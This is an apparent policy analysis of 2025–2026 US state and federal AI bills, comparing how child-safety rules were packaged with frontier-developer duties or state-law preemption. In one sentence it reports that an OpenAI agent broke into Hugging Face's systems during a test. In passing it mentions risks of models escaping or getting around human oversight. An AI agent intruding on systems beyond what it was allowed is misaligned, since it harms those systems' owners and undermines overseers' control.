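Few large companies depended on Section 230 when it passed. Social networks, review sites and video platforms later grew up under its protection, and they had the money and motive to defend it. Congress still narrowed the law in 2018, removing the protection for some claims about sex trafficking. The House voted 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2, which shows that a popular provision against a specific harm can narrow even a well-defended law.

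Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, so its history bears on proposals to combine federal child-safety rules with preemption of state AI laws. If courts struck down the child-safety rules, the preemption clause could survive. AI companies would by then have built their businesses around a single national rule, and state legislators who wanted to restore their own duties on frontier AI developers would face opposition from some of the richest companies ever to defend a provision.

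## State AI bills that joined child safety to frontier duties, and states that kept them apart

In 2026, legislators in Connecticut and Utah each combined child-safety rules with duties for frontier AI developers in one bill. Connecticut's bill passed by a wide margin and became law, while Utah's stalled after the White House objected. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws separately from child-safety rules. These five states are the closest available test of whether combining the two helps a bill pass, but they differ in so many ways that the bargaining behind each bill is better evidence than the number that passed or failed.

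### How Connecticut assembled SB 5

Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed SB 5 on 27 May 2026. Its 39 sections include rules for *AI companions*, chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. The law also requires employers to tell job applicants when software plays a substantial part in a hiring decision, and social media platforms to get a parent's consent before showing minors a personalised feed. Only section 2 places duties on frontier developers. Many of the other sections set up training courses, studies and rules for state agencies that use AI.

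The Connecticut General Assembly's official history of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the bill on 21 April and the House on 1 May. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut’s New Omnibus AI Law*, instead gives 11 May, the date the bill became Public Act 26-15. The vote was 32 to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House, and CT Mirror reported support from both parties in each chamber.

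SB 5's lead author was James Maroney, a Democratic senator who had failed to pass broad AI rules in each of the two previous years. In April he replaced the bill's entire text with an amendment that included parts of two bills the governor had requested. One, SB 86, covered chatbots and a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies test products under lighter rules. The other, HB 5037, restricted minors' use of social media and had reached the House calendar on 26 March (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms*, 2026). Its social media rules became law as part of SB 5, which makes HB 5037 a hitchhiker bill.

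CT Mirror's reporter took the amendment as a sign that Lamont was now willing to let his own proposals pass or fail with Maroney's. House leaders, who had refused to hold a vote on AI rules the year before, then brought the bill to the floor.

The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) lists several provisions that the amendment also removed, including a rule against using AI to get around state employees' union contracts and a program that would have given companies some legal protection for following approved guidelines. The amendment added a pilot program for independent organisations to check whether companies comply with AI and privacy laws. Fathom, a group that promotes such checks, had argued for them at the committee's hearing in March.

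### Why SB 2 failed the year before

Maroney's 2025 bill, SB 2, was also a package, combining a new crime of sharing sexual deepfakes with broad rules for businesses that use AI. The committee's version also set requirements for developers and for general-purpose AI models, but the Senate removed them before passing the bill, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025). The vote was 32 to 4, the same as the Senate vote on SB 5 a year later.

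The Connecticut House never voted on *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The General Assembly's official history of the bill ends on 16 May 2025, when it reached the House calendar. Governor Lamont had threatened a veto, and Speaker Matt Ritter declined to call the bill for a vote, as he had with a similar one in 2024.

Lamont objected to regulating AI state by state. *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* (Craven, 2025) quotes him worrying about a "patchwork quilt of regulations" in which Connecticut's would be among the strictest. His chief innovation officer argued that a state with 1 percent of the country's population shouldn't be one of the first to act. CBIA, the state's main business lobby, made a similar case in *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025) and added that giving people a human review of decisions against them could be costly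 for employers.

Lamont supported creating the deepfake crime, but he didn't need SB 2 to get it. CT Mirror (2025) reported that legislators put it in that year's budget bill, along with money for AI training. He therefore had almost no reason to accept the rest of SB 2 just to get that provision.

By 2026 Lamont probably had three reasons to be more willing to accept SB 5 than he had been to accept SB 2. First, he had less to object to. SB 2 would have covered AI used in decisions about loans, housing, education and jobs, and would have let people appeal some of them, while SB 5 covers only employment decisions and gives no right of appeal. Second, SB 5 included his own proposals. Third, he may have been less sure of passing those proposals separately, since the Senate's Democratic leaders co-sponsored SB 5 and could have held back HB 5037 if he had blocked SB 5. No public record shows that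 they threatened to do so.

Other things had changed too. The state's attorney general backed the bill in the first days of the session, and senators could point to recent deaths linked to chatbots. Comparing SB 2 with SB 5 therefore can't show how much of the difference came from packaging. It does show that Maroney's obstacle was getting a deal with the governor, since SB 2 already had an overwhelming majority in the Senate.

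### How little SB 5 asks of frontier developers

Section 2 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the public. By January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report such dangers within the company. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the law borrows its main terms from California's and New York's frontier laws but leaves out their largest requirements. The law doesn't require developers to publish a safety framework or transparency reports, and it doesn't set up a system for them to report serious incidents to the state.

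The duties were heavier when the bill left its first committee. The office's earlier analysis, also called *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), describes that version.

| | Committee version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| After an anonymous report | Investigate, and immediately eliminate any danger found | Keep the employee and directors informed |
| Updates to the employee | Every month | "Reasonable" updates |
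| A model escaping human control | Counts as a catastrophic risk | Not listed as a separate risk |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1,000 about every minute. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to comply, which is probably a bigger threat than the fine.

Legislators weakened the child-safety rules as well. The committee version let families sue over chatbots that harmed minors, while the final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The committee approved the stronger text 21 to 0. The concessions came after that vote, but the public record doesn't show who asked for each one.

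Technology companies objected to the frontier section. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that terms such as "frontier developer" were so imprecise that the bill could cover ordinary office software and customer service chatbots. CBIA, a business lobby, questioned in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* whether AI needed special whistleblower rules on top of the state's existing ones. A consortium of colleges wanted a narrower definition so that the law wouldn't cover university research.

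Most of the business testimony was about hiring, though. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) summarises objections to the hiring rules from staffing agencies, private colleges and cable companies. The restaurant industry also asked for changes to reduce costs for small businesses. The hiring rules seem to have been the most contested part of the package, while the frontier section seems to have been a minor part that few legislators cared enough about to vote against.

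Supporters also concentrated on other parts of the bill. Senate Democrats submitted identical testimony about discrimination in hiring, the state's economy, and minors whom chatbots had encouraged to attempt suicide. Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, did praise the whistleblower protections but thought the bar for a catastrophic risk was too high. The final law generally requires a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

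The House debate offers some evidence that child safety made a no vote harder. Christie Carpino, a Republican, said she couldn't vote no and hope that ignoring AI and social media would make the state better. Another Republican, Joe Hoxha, said the matter was too important for young people to wait for the federal government. But several Republicans said the final text had dealt with their worries about small businesses, so they may have voted for the bill mainly because it had become less demanding.

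SB 5 is therefore good evidence that a light frontier duty can become law as part of a package, but much weaker evidence that a heavy one can, because the whistleblower rules might well have passed alone. Section 2 looks more like an agreed attachment, as defined earlier, than a rider that needed a popular bill to pass.

The package could still lead to more demanding rules. A working group must propose legislation on subjects including general-purpose AI models. The pilot program, which runs until June 2030, can approve up to five independent organisations from July 2027. Those organisations would have a financial interest in making the program permanent, which is the kind of support Patashnik thinks helps a reform last.

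### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed HB 286, which had a heavier frontier duty and fewer other parts. It would have required AI developers to share plans for protecting the public and plans for protecting children, and to report safety incidents. Fiefia told a House committee that the bill wouldn't interfere with how companies developed their models. The committee approved it unanimously.

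The White House then sent Utah a letter opposing the bill and calling it "unfixable". Utah House leaders put the bill on hold, and it was still on hold in late February, when *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) described the dispute. The Speaker, Mike Schultz, said he could understand the administration's concern about state laws that touched on national security. That concern applied to the public safety half of the bill, but the hold also covered the children's plans.

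Schultz could put off HB 286 without seeming to abandon child safety, because the House had other bills on the subject. One was the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which Fiefia had also sponsored. It would have banned chatbots from giving minors sexual content or encouraging them to harm themselves, and required chatbots to remind minors every hour that they weren't talking to a person. Schultz said the House would "for sure" move forward with it, and by late February it had gone to the Senate. Another bill, requiring platforms to get people's consent before creating sexual deepfakes of them, had passed the House unanimously.

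Fiefia had good reason to sponsor both bills, since the narrower chatbot bill might pass even if the combined bill, HB 286, failed. But the chatbot bill also reduced the pressure on his colleagues to accept HB 286. A legislator who cared about children and didn't want a fight with the White House could vote for the chatbot bill and let HB 286 wait. The sponsors had also polled voters, but they couldn't have learned about opposition in Washington from a poll.

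Parents who had lost children to online harms did not treat the separate bill as a substitute. Their group, ParentsRISE!, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders to ask them to advance HB 286, which it called "the bare minimum". They also complained that the White House had offered no specific objections or amendments. Their support is the best evidence from the five states that pairing a frontier duty with child safety can win the duty committed allies. But the parents had a direct interest in the bill's plans for children, so they might not have campaigned for the public safety plans alone.

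The chatbot bill doesn't seem to have become law either. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, list every state with a companion chatbot law as of 1 September, and Utah isn't among them. Utah does have an earlier law on chatbots that offer mental health care. The deepfake bill, which would have made platforms disclose data about where an image came from and how someone had altered it, probably did become law. In May, Future of Privacy Forum counted Utah among the states with a law on such data.

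If the chatbot bill did fail, separating it from the frontier duty was not enough to save it. But it got further than HB 286, the combined bill, in the same chamber and session and with the same sponsor. That makes it hard to attribute what happened to HB 286 to a general lack of interest in AI rules.

Lamont also had more to gain from a package than the White House did. He wanted the sandbox and the social media rules, so Maroney had something to offer him. The Trump administration had no particular need for Utah's child-protection plans and lost little without them. Adding popular provisions can win over an opponent who wants them, but it does much less to sway one who can do without them, except by making the opposition look bad.

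### Three states that passed frontier laws separately

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder frontier law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to Center Forward (2026), SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and protects whistleblowers. California passed its chatbot law, SB 243, as a separate bill in 2025. Supporters of frontier duties won the governor's signature by changing the duties themselves, without adding a child-safety provision.

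New York reached a similar result in a different order. Its governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier law, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported in its April update that legislators had passed amendments matching the terms she had set. Because the amendments were part of the deal that got the law signed, their passage within months is poor evidence that laws passed separately are fragile.

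New York legislators passed the state's chatbot law in a 2025 budget bill, separately from the frontier duty. Connecticut created its deepfake crime the same way, which suggests that legislators can often pass popular harm provisions more easily in another bill than in a contested AI bill.

Illinois passed the most demanding of the three frontier laws, SB 315. The legislature sent the bill to the governor on 26 June 2026, and it became law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following California's law and New York's amended one, but Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Greenberg Traurig says the auditors must have expertise in frontier models and no financial conflicts, and that companies must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. The audits don't begin until January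 2028, so opponents have more than a year to seek a postponement before any audit firm depends on the work.

Illinois is the strongest evidence that a frontier duty can pass without a general companion chatbot law. Its legislators passed a far heavier frontier duty than Connecticut's, yet the state isn't on Tobey and colleagues' list and, like Utah, has only a narrower law on mental health chatbots.

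They had other advantages. Once California and New York had acted, large developers already had to write safety frameworks and report incidents, so a third state's nearly identical rules added little to their costs. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI saw the matching state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

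Copying another state's law may therefore reduce opposition to a frontier duty enough for it to pass, as packaging is supposed to do. Packaging the duty with a popular chatbot rule gives legislators a reason to accept the duty's burden, while copying reduces that burden. Connecticut could have copied more of California's requirements, but its frontier section borrowed only the definitions and some of the whistleblower rules.

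### Comparing the five states

| State | Frontier duties | Companion chatbot rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Whistleblower protection, internal reporting | In the same bill | Law, May 2026 |
| Utah | Public safety plans, incident reports | Child-protection plans in the same bill, chatbot rules in another | Combined bill stalled |
| California | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Separate bill | Both became law in 2025 |
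| New York | Similar to California's | In a budget bill | Both became law in 2025, frontier law amended in 2026 |
| Illinois | Similar to California's, plus yearly audits | No general law by September 2026 | Frontier law, 2026 |

All three separate frontier bills listed here became law, but only one of the two combined bills did. This comparison is unfair to combined bills, since the separate ones are listed partly because they passed. A full count of separate frontier bills would also include SB 1047 and any bills that died in committee.

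The table also shows weaker frontier duties where bills were packaged. Connecticut's packaged law requires the least of frontier developers, and Illinois's separate law requires the most. Packaging might have weakened Connecticut's duties, since a negotiator with many provisions to protect can give up a minor one. But Maroney may have wanted only whistleblower rules from the start. Even the committee version didn't require safety frameworks, so bargaining over the package can't explain most of the gap with Illinois.

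Party control explains where frontier duties passed at least as well as packaging does. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in the four states that passed them, while Republicans controlled both in Utah. Chatbot rules are much less partisan. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control that had passed companion chatbot or similar laws that year.

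Sponsors are more likely to need to pair a frontier duty with a popular measure, such as child safety, in a Republican state, where the duty has less support of its own. But legislators there are also more likely to listen to a Republican White House that opposes the duty. In a Democratic state, the White House has less influence, but sponsors also have less need to combine the duty with something more popular.

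Federal pressure grew between the first of these laws and the last. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order threatening to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with narrowing or rolling back legislation in Utah, Texas and Colorado. Democrats control Colorado, so party alone doesn't decide how a state responds. California had signed SB 53 more than two months before the order, so that bill's success doesn't show that a separate bill would have survived the pressure Utah faced.

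Illinois and Connecticut both acted after the order, under similar federal pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic senator who sponsored the Illinois bill, dismissed Trump's threat. One state joined child safety to frontier duties, the other kept them apart, and both succeeded. A Democratic state in 2026 could therefore succeed with or without pairing the two, though Connecticut's duties were probably too light to attract much federal attention.

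Ten of the twelve states on Tobey and colleagues' list of chatbot laws have no comprehensive frontier law. Legislators elsewhere, and the companies that lobby them, can see that companion chatbot rules regularly pass without frontier duties. That makes it harder for a sponsor to threaten credibly that child-safety rules will fail unless the bill also includes frontier duties.

A better test would be a legislature that considered the same duty both alone and in a package. Utah came closest, because its House had a combined bill and a separate chatbot bill in the same session. But nobody there proposed the public safety plans without the child safety plans. Utah's experience can therefore suggest that including the public safety plans made the child safety plans less likely to pass, but it doesn't show whether the combination helped the public safety plans.

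## AI provisions attached to larger bills in the US Congress

In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress tried to attach preemption to larger bills more often than any other contested AI measure. Preemption would override state AI laws, including the frontier duties in California and New York. Supporters of frontier duties can still learn from these attempts because they face a similar problem. Many members disliked preemption, so its backers needed to attach it to something popular.

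### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill built around tax cuts. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, although party leaders would more likely have dropped the clause to keep her support. The House vote fits Krutz's argument that packages help contested measures escape notice.

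The clause went unnoticed at first, but by the end of June, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to it. So had Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. According to the PBS report *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, she wrote that a moratorium would give companies free rein to release products that groom children and encourage suicide.

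Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, tried to win over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of its Republican opponents. They agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on copying artists' voices, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the Nashville music industry had championed. But the exemptions covered only laws that didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought companies could use that condition to challenge almost any child-safety law.

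Blackburn soon pulled out of the deal. She said Congress shouldn't block state protections until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She then joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

The fight was probably much closer than that vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the moratorium, its opponents needed four Republican votes. According to Fox News, Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had joined forces against it, and Susan Collins of Maine also backed the amendment. Without Blackburn, the vote might have been a tie, and a tied amendment fails. Once she withdrew from the compromise, the moratorium's supporters expected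 to lose, and nearly all of them, including Cruz, voted to remove it. He told reporters that the compromise could have "passed easily" with her support, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

Later that day the Senate passed the rest of the budget bill. Republicans wanted the tax cuts badly, but they could get them without the moratorium, because a simple majority could remove it and leave everything else in place. Cruz had tied the moratorium to broadband funding to get it past the Byrd rule, but the funding condition put pressure on state governments rather than on the senators whose votes he needed.

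### The defence bill in 2025

Preemption's backers next turned to the annual defence authorization bill, an attractive vehicle because Congress passes one every year. The fiscal 2026 bill ran to almost 3,100 pages, and when the Senate approved it, it was about to become law for the 65th year in a row, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025). The chambers also vote on a negotiated final text that members normally can't amend, so opponents would have found preemption harder to remove than it was from the budget bill.

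In November 2025, President Trump called for a single federal standard and suggested putting it in the defence bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by 19 November Republican lawmakers were again circulating preemption language. In early December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill wasn't the best place for preemption. The final text left it out, which Hawley welcomed, according to Fox News.

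A rule against floor amendments protects a rider only once it is in the text. This kind of agenda control didn't help preemption's backers because party leaders needed votes from both parties to pass the defence bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats could refuse to support a final text that included preemption. Some Republicans objected too. Similarly, congressional staff told Reynolds and Hanson that senior members of both parties have to agree to an addition to a spending package.

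The House passed the compromise on 10 December, and the Senate later passed it 77 to 20. The day after the House vote, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can't override state law the way a statute can, so supporters of preemption still needed a bill.

### The offer to trade preemption for child safety

In 2025, Blackburn had named her price for preemption. A year later, the White House offered to pay it. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, describes negotiations between the administration and key senators over a package that Blackburn was drafting. Congress would block state AI laws for three years and in return pass three measures:

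- the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, whose Senate version would require platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind
- the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness
- a federal requirement for age verification

This was much more like a logroll than the earlier attempts, because supporters of child safety would have received something in exchange for their votes. They also had reason to doubt they could get it another way. The Senate had passed KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024, but it never became law, and by the end of June 2026 it had not advanced in the new Congress. The tax cuts and the defence bill had been much more likely than KOSA to pass without a preemption deal.

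Free speech groups objected to the online safety bills, the popular half of the trade, and privacy advocates objected to age checks. A package that also blocked state AI laws would therefore have faced two separate groups of opponents, as in Kadane's example of a bill that fails because each part has different opponents. The White House also had to win over the House, whose leaders disagreed with the Senate about KOSA.

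On 29 June the House passed its own child-safety package, the KIDS Act, without preemption. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes it as a compromise between Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat. An earlier version had advanced on party lines. The compromise limits minors' use of disappearing messages, requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and requires age checks on pornography sites, but it leaves out KOSA's duty to design for children's safety.

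The bill passed 267 to 117 under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. It needed 256 of the 384 votes cast, so it would have failed if 12 supporters had switched sides. Adding preemption could easily have turned that many supporters against it. Even without preemption, 44 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, cited their warning when she voted no.

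The House vote also weakened the case for the trade. Members who wanted some federal protection for children could now get it by passing the House bill, without accepting preemption. Supporters of KOSA's design duty saw the House bill as a threat because passing it might reduce the pressure for a stronger law. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who had co-sponsored the 2025 amendment against the moratorium, called it "bad legislation with a good title". She and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had urged the House to reject it.

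PYMNTS reported that senators were expected to return to preemption in later negotiations. But nothing from the trade had become law by 3 August. On that date, the Take It Down Act was still the only enacted bill listed in the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selection of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe.

The offer should worry supporters of state duties on frontier AI developers even though it stalled. The 2025 moratorium threatened both child-safety laws and frontier AI laws, so parents' groups helped to defeat it. A deal that gave those groups a strong federal law could remove them from the coalition while still blocking the state frontier duties. Joel Thayer (2026), in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*, an opinion piece in the conservative Daily Signal, argues that preemption is a bargain in which broader preemption requires broader federal protections.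 But broad protections for children would not replace a lost duty to report AI incidents.

### The offer to trade preemption for frontier duties

In the week before the White House's offer became public, six House members proposed different terms for preemption. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two more members from each party. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and replace them with federal duties for frontier AI.

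Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, respond to serious incidents and protect unreleased models from theft. The framework would also have to cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight. Companies could owe up to $1 million for each day they broke the rules.

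States could still regulate how people use AI, so most rules on companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes would probably survive. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. But the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. An administration that disliked frontier duties could therefore take over a state's case and pursue it weakly.

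Some of the groups that most wanted duties on frontier AI developers opposed accepting preemption of state laws in exchange. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum for state laws into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he didn't think its protections justified overriding state laws.

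Their opposition makes sense because state frontier laws already provided much of what the draft offered. Groups that rejected the federal draft would keep those state duties and could try to pass more in other states. As more states pass frontier laws, safety groups gain less from a federal duty and developers gain more from a single national rule, so developers would have to offer more to make the exchange attractive.

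The two offers also competed with each other. If supporters of preemption could get three years of it by passing child-safety bills, they had less reason to accept frontier duties. A company concerned mainly about frontier rules would have preferred the White House's offer, because its three bills would have placed most of their burdens on social media platforms and websites.

### The FRONTIER Act and other separate bills

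On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It provides text for one part of the June draft and would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
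| Subjects | Frontier models, the workforce, sharing of cyberthreat information | Frontier models |
| Companies covered | For the main duties, those with over $500 million in revenue | Depends on size and spending on AI research |
| Frontier duties | Safety frameworks, audits, whistleblower protection | Transparency reports, audits, incident reports, risk assessments |
| State laws | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Aims for uniform national standards |
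| Progress | Released for comment in June 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 and sent to two committees |

The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the draft, but its sponsors still want to limit differences between states. Their summary presents the bill's uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Rep. Obernolte's office promised developers "a single, clear national standard" in a statement. Federal duties can't create a single standard if states can still add their own, so the bill's stated purpose suggests that it is meant to replace state frontier duties. The bill is better seen as a smaller version of the June bargain than as a frontier duty with no conditions attached.

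Besides its frontier part, the June draft would have renewed a law on sharing information about cyberthreats, and disputes over the federal cybersecurity agency had already delayed that renewal. Splitting off the frontier part means it doesn't have to wait for members to settle those disputes.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill by early September beyond its referral on the day it was introduced. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, had wanted the committee to revise and vote on it that month. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that he also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems. In July, OpenAI had admitted that during a test, one of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

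Other members responded to the new risks with separate bills. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists two from the same week as the FRONTIER Act. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed testing frontier models before release and creating a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

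In September 2026, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The White House preferred a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September.

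Duties on frontier AI developers had trouble in Congress even when members proposed them as standalone bills. Attempts to pass the bills quickly in the Senate were blocked, but this doesn't show that a majority opposed them, because the fast track usually requires unanimous consent. When a single senator can block that route and the leadership won't provide floor time, sponsors look for a larger bill to attach their proposals to.

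Cruz was drafting an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Semafor described it as the only such bill with a chance before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Thune's involvement probably matters more than the number of sponsors, because he decides what the Senate votes on and can look for a larger bill to attach this one to.

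### Popular bills that also needed a vehicle

A frontier duty attached to a harm provision can pass Congress only if leaders bring the harm provision to a vote. Even very popular harm provisions have struggled to get a vote.

In December 2024, congressional leaders included the Take It Down Act in a large bill to keep the government open. Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked the bill for reasons that had little to do with deepfakes, and Congress passed a much shorter one without the act. Congress later passed the act on its own, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. An attached measure can therefore fail because of a dispute over something else in the package, even when hardly anyone objects to the measure itself.

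S. 1837, the DEFIANCE Act, has had less success as a separate bill. It would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes, and defendants could include people who possess or produce such images and intend to disclose them. The Senate passed it in January 2026. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the House still hadn't taken it up on 17 November, when campaigners including Paris Hilton held a press conference to ask for a vote.

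A threat to let a harm provision fail unless a frontier duty also passes should be more believable in Congress than in the states, because even popular bills can wait years in Congress. But a bill still waiting for floor time can't carry other provisions into law. Attaching a frontier duty to the DEFIANCE Act, for example, would give House leaders another reason not to schedule it. The realistic vehicle is usually a spending or defence bill, where harm provisions and frontier duties compete for space.

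### The defence bill at the end of 2026

The fiscal 2027 defence bill was still unfinished in early December. The two versions are H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). A final version would need much wider support to pass the Senate.

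Senators wanted to include several AI and online safety measures in the defence bill. A bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated their abuse, and would penalise certain platforms that failed to report child sexual abuse material. The Senate version of the defence bill included this measure in its *manager's amendment*, a collection of changes that a bill's leaders offer together. Durbin, who was about to retire, urged Congress to pass the defence bill before the session ended.

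His measure has several features that Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees looked for in an attachment. It has sponsors from both parties, and its inclusion in the manager's amendment suggests that the bill's managers accepted it. It is more like an agreed measure that needs a larger bill to carry it than a contested one that needs a popular bill to win votes.

Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The idea became more prominent in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow their AI development, and chatbot subscribers sued them and two other companies for allegedly breaking competition law.

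Supporters of duties on frontier AI developers could offer the developers an antitrust exemption in exchange for accepting those duties. This might be a smaller concession than preemption, because it would leave state laws in place. But if Congress grants the exemption separately, developers get it without accepting any duty, and a later sponsor has less to bargain with. The exemption's effect on safety would also depend on its limits, since companies could use a broad one to coordinate on matters other than safety.

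A third group of members wanted stricter controls on AI chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties pushed for new controls in the defence bill. Export controls are closer to the bill's main subject than rules for chatbots or social media, so their inclusion was probably easier to justify.

By 3 December the defence bill itself needed another bill to carry it. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Thune had started the process for a shell bill that could carry the defence bill, the farm bill and temporary government funding. Existing funding was due to run out on 11 December. Thune said negotiators might release the text that weekend, but the deal wasn't settled, and a Democratic proposal to block money for offensive operations against Iran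 could still divide them. Neither the child-exploitation measure nor the antitrust exemption was guaranteed to be in the final text.

If the package failed over Iran, Durbin's measure could fail with it, much as the Take It Down Act did in 2024. With the deadline so close, anyone else would find it very hard to remove a contested AI provision that both sides' negotiators had accepted.

### Which conditions for pairing were met

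The formal models suggest that pairing a contested provision with a popular one works when opponents of the contested provision want the popular one enough to accept both, can't easily get it another way, and can't separate the two. None of the attempts to pass preemption met all three conditions.

| Attempt | Did opponents want the other part? | Could they get it without preemption? | Could they separate the two? |
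|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget bill | Republicans did, Democrats didn't | Yes | Yes, by a simple majority |
| 2025 defence bill | Many in both parties did | Yes | They could keep preemption out of the final text |
| Child-safety trade, 2026 | Some did | A weaker version, through the House bill | The House passed its own package |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Many safety groups did | Partly, through state laws | The draft didn't reach a vote |

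The second condition was the hardest to meet. In 2025, nobody believed that Republicans would give up their tax cuts or that Congress would go without a defence bill over preemption. The 2026 proposals were more serious bargains because they offered members something they were less sure of getting otherwise, but opponents still had alternatives.

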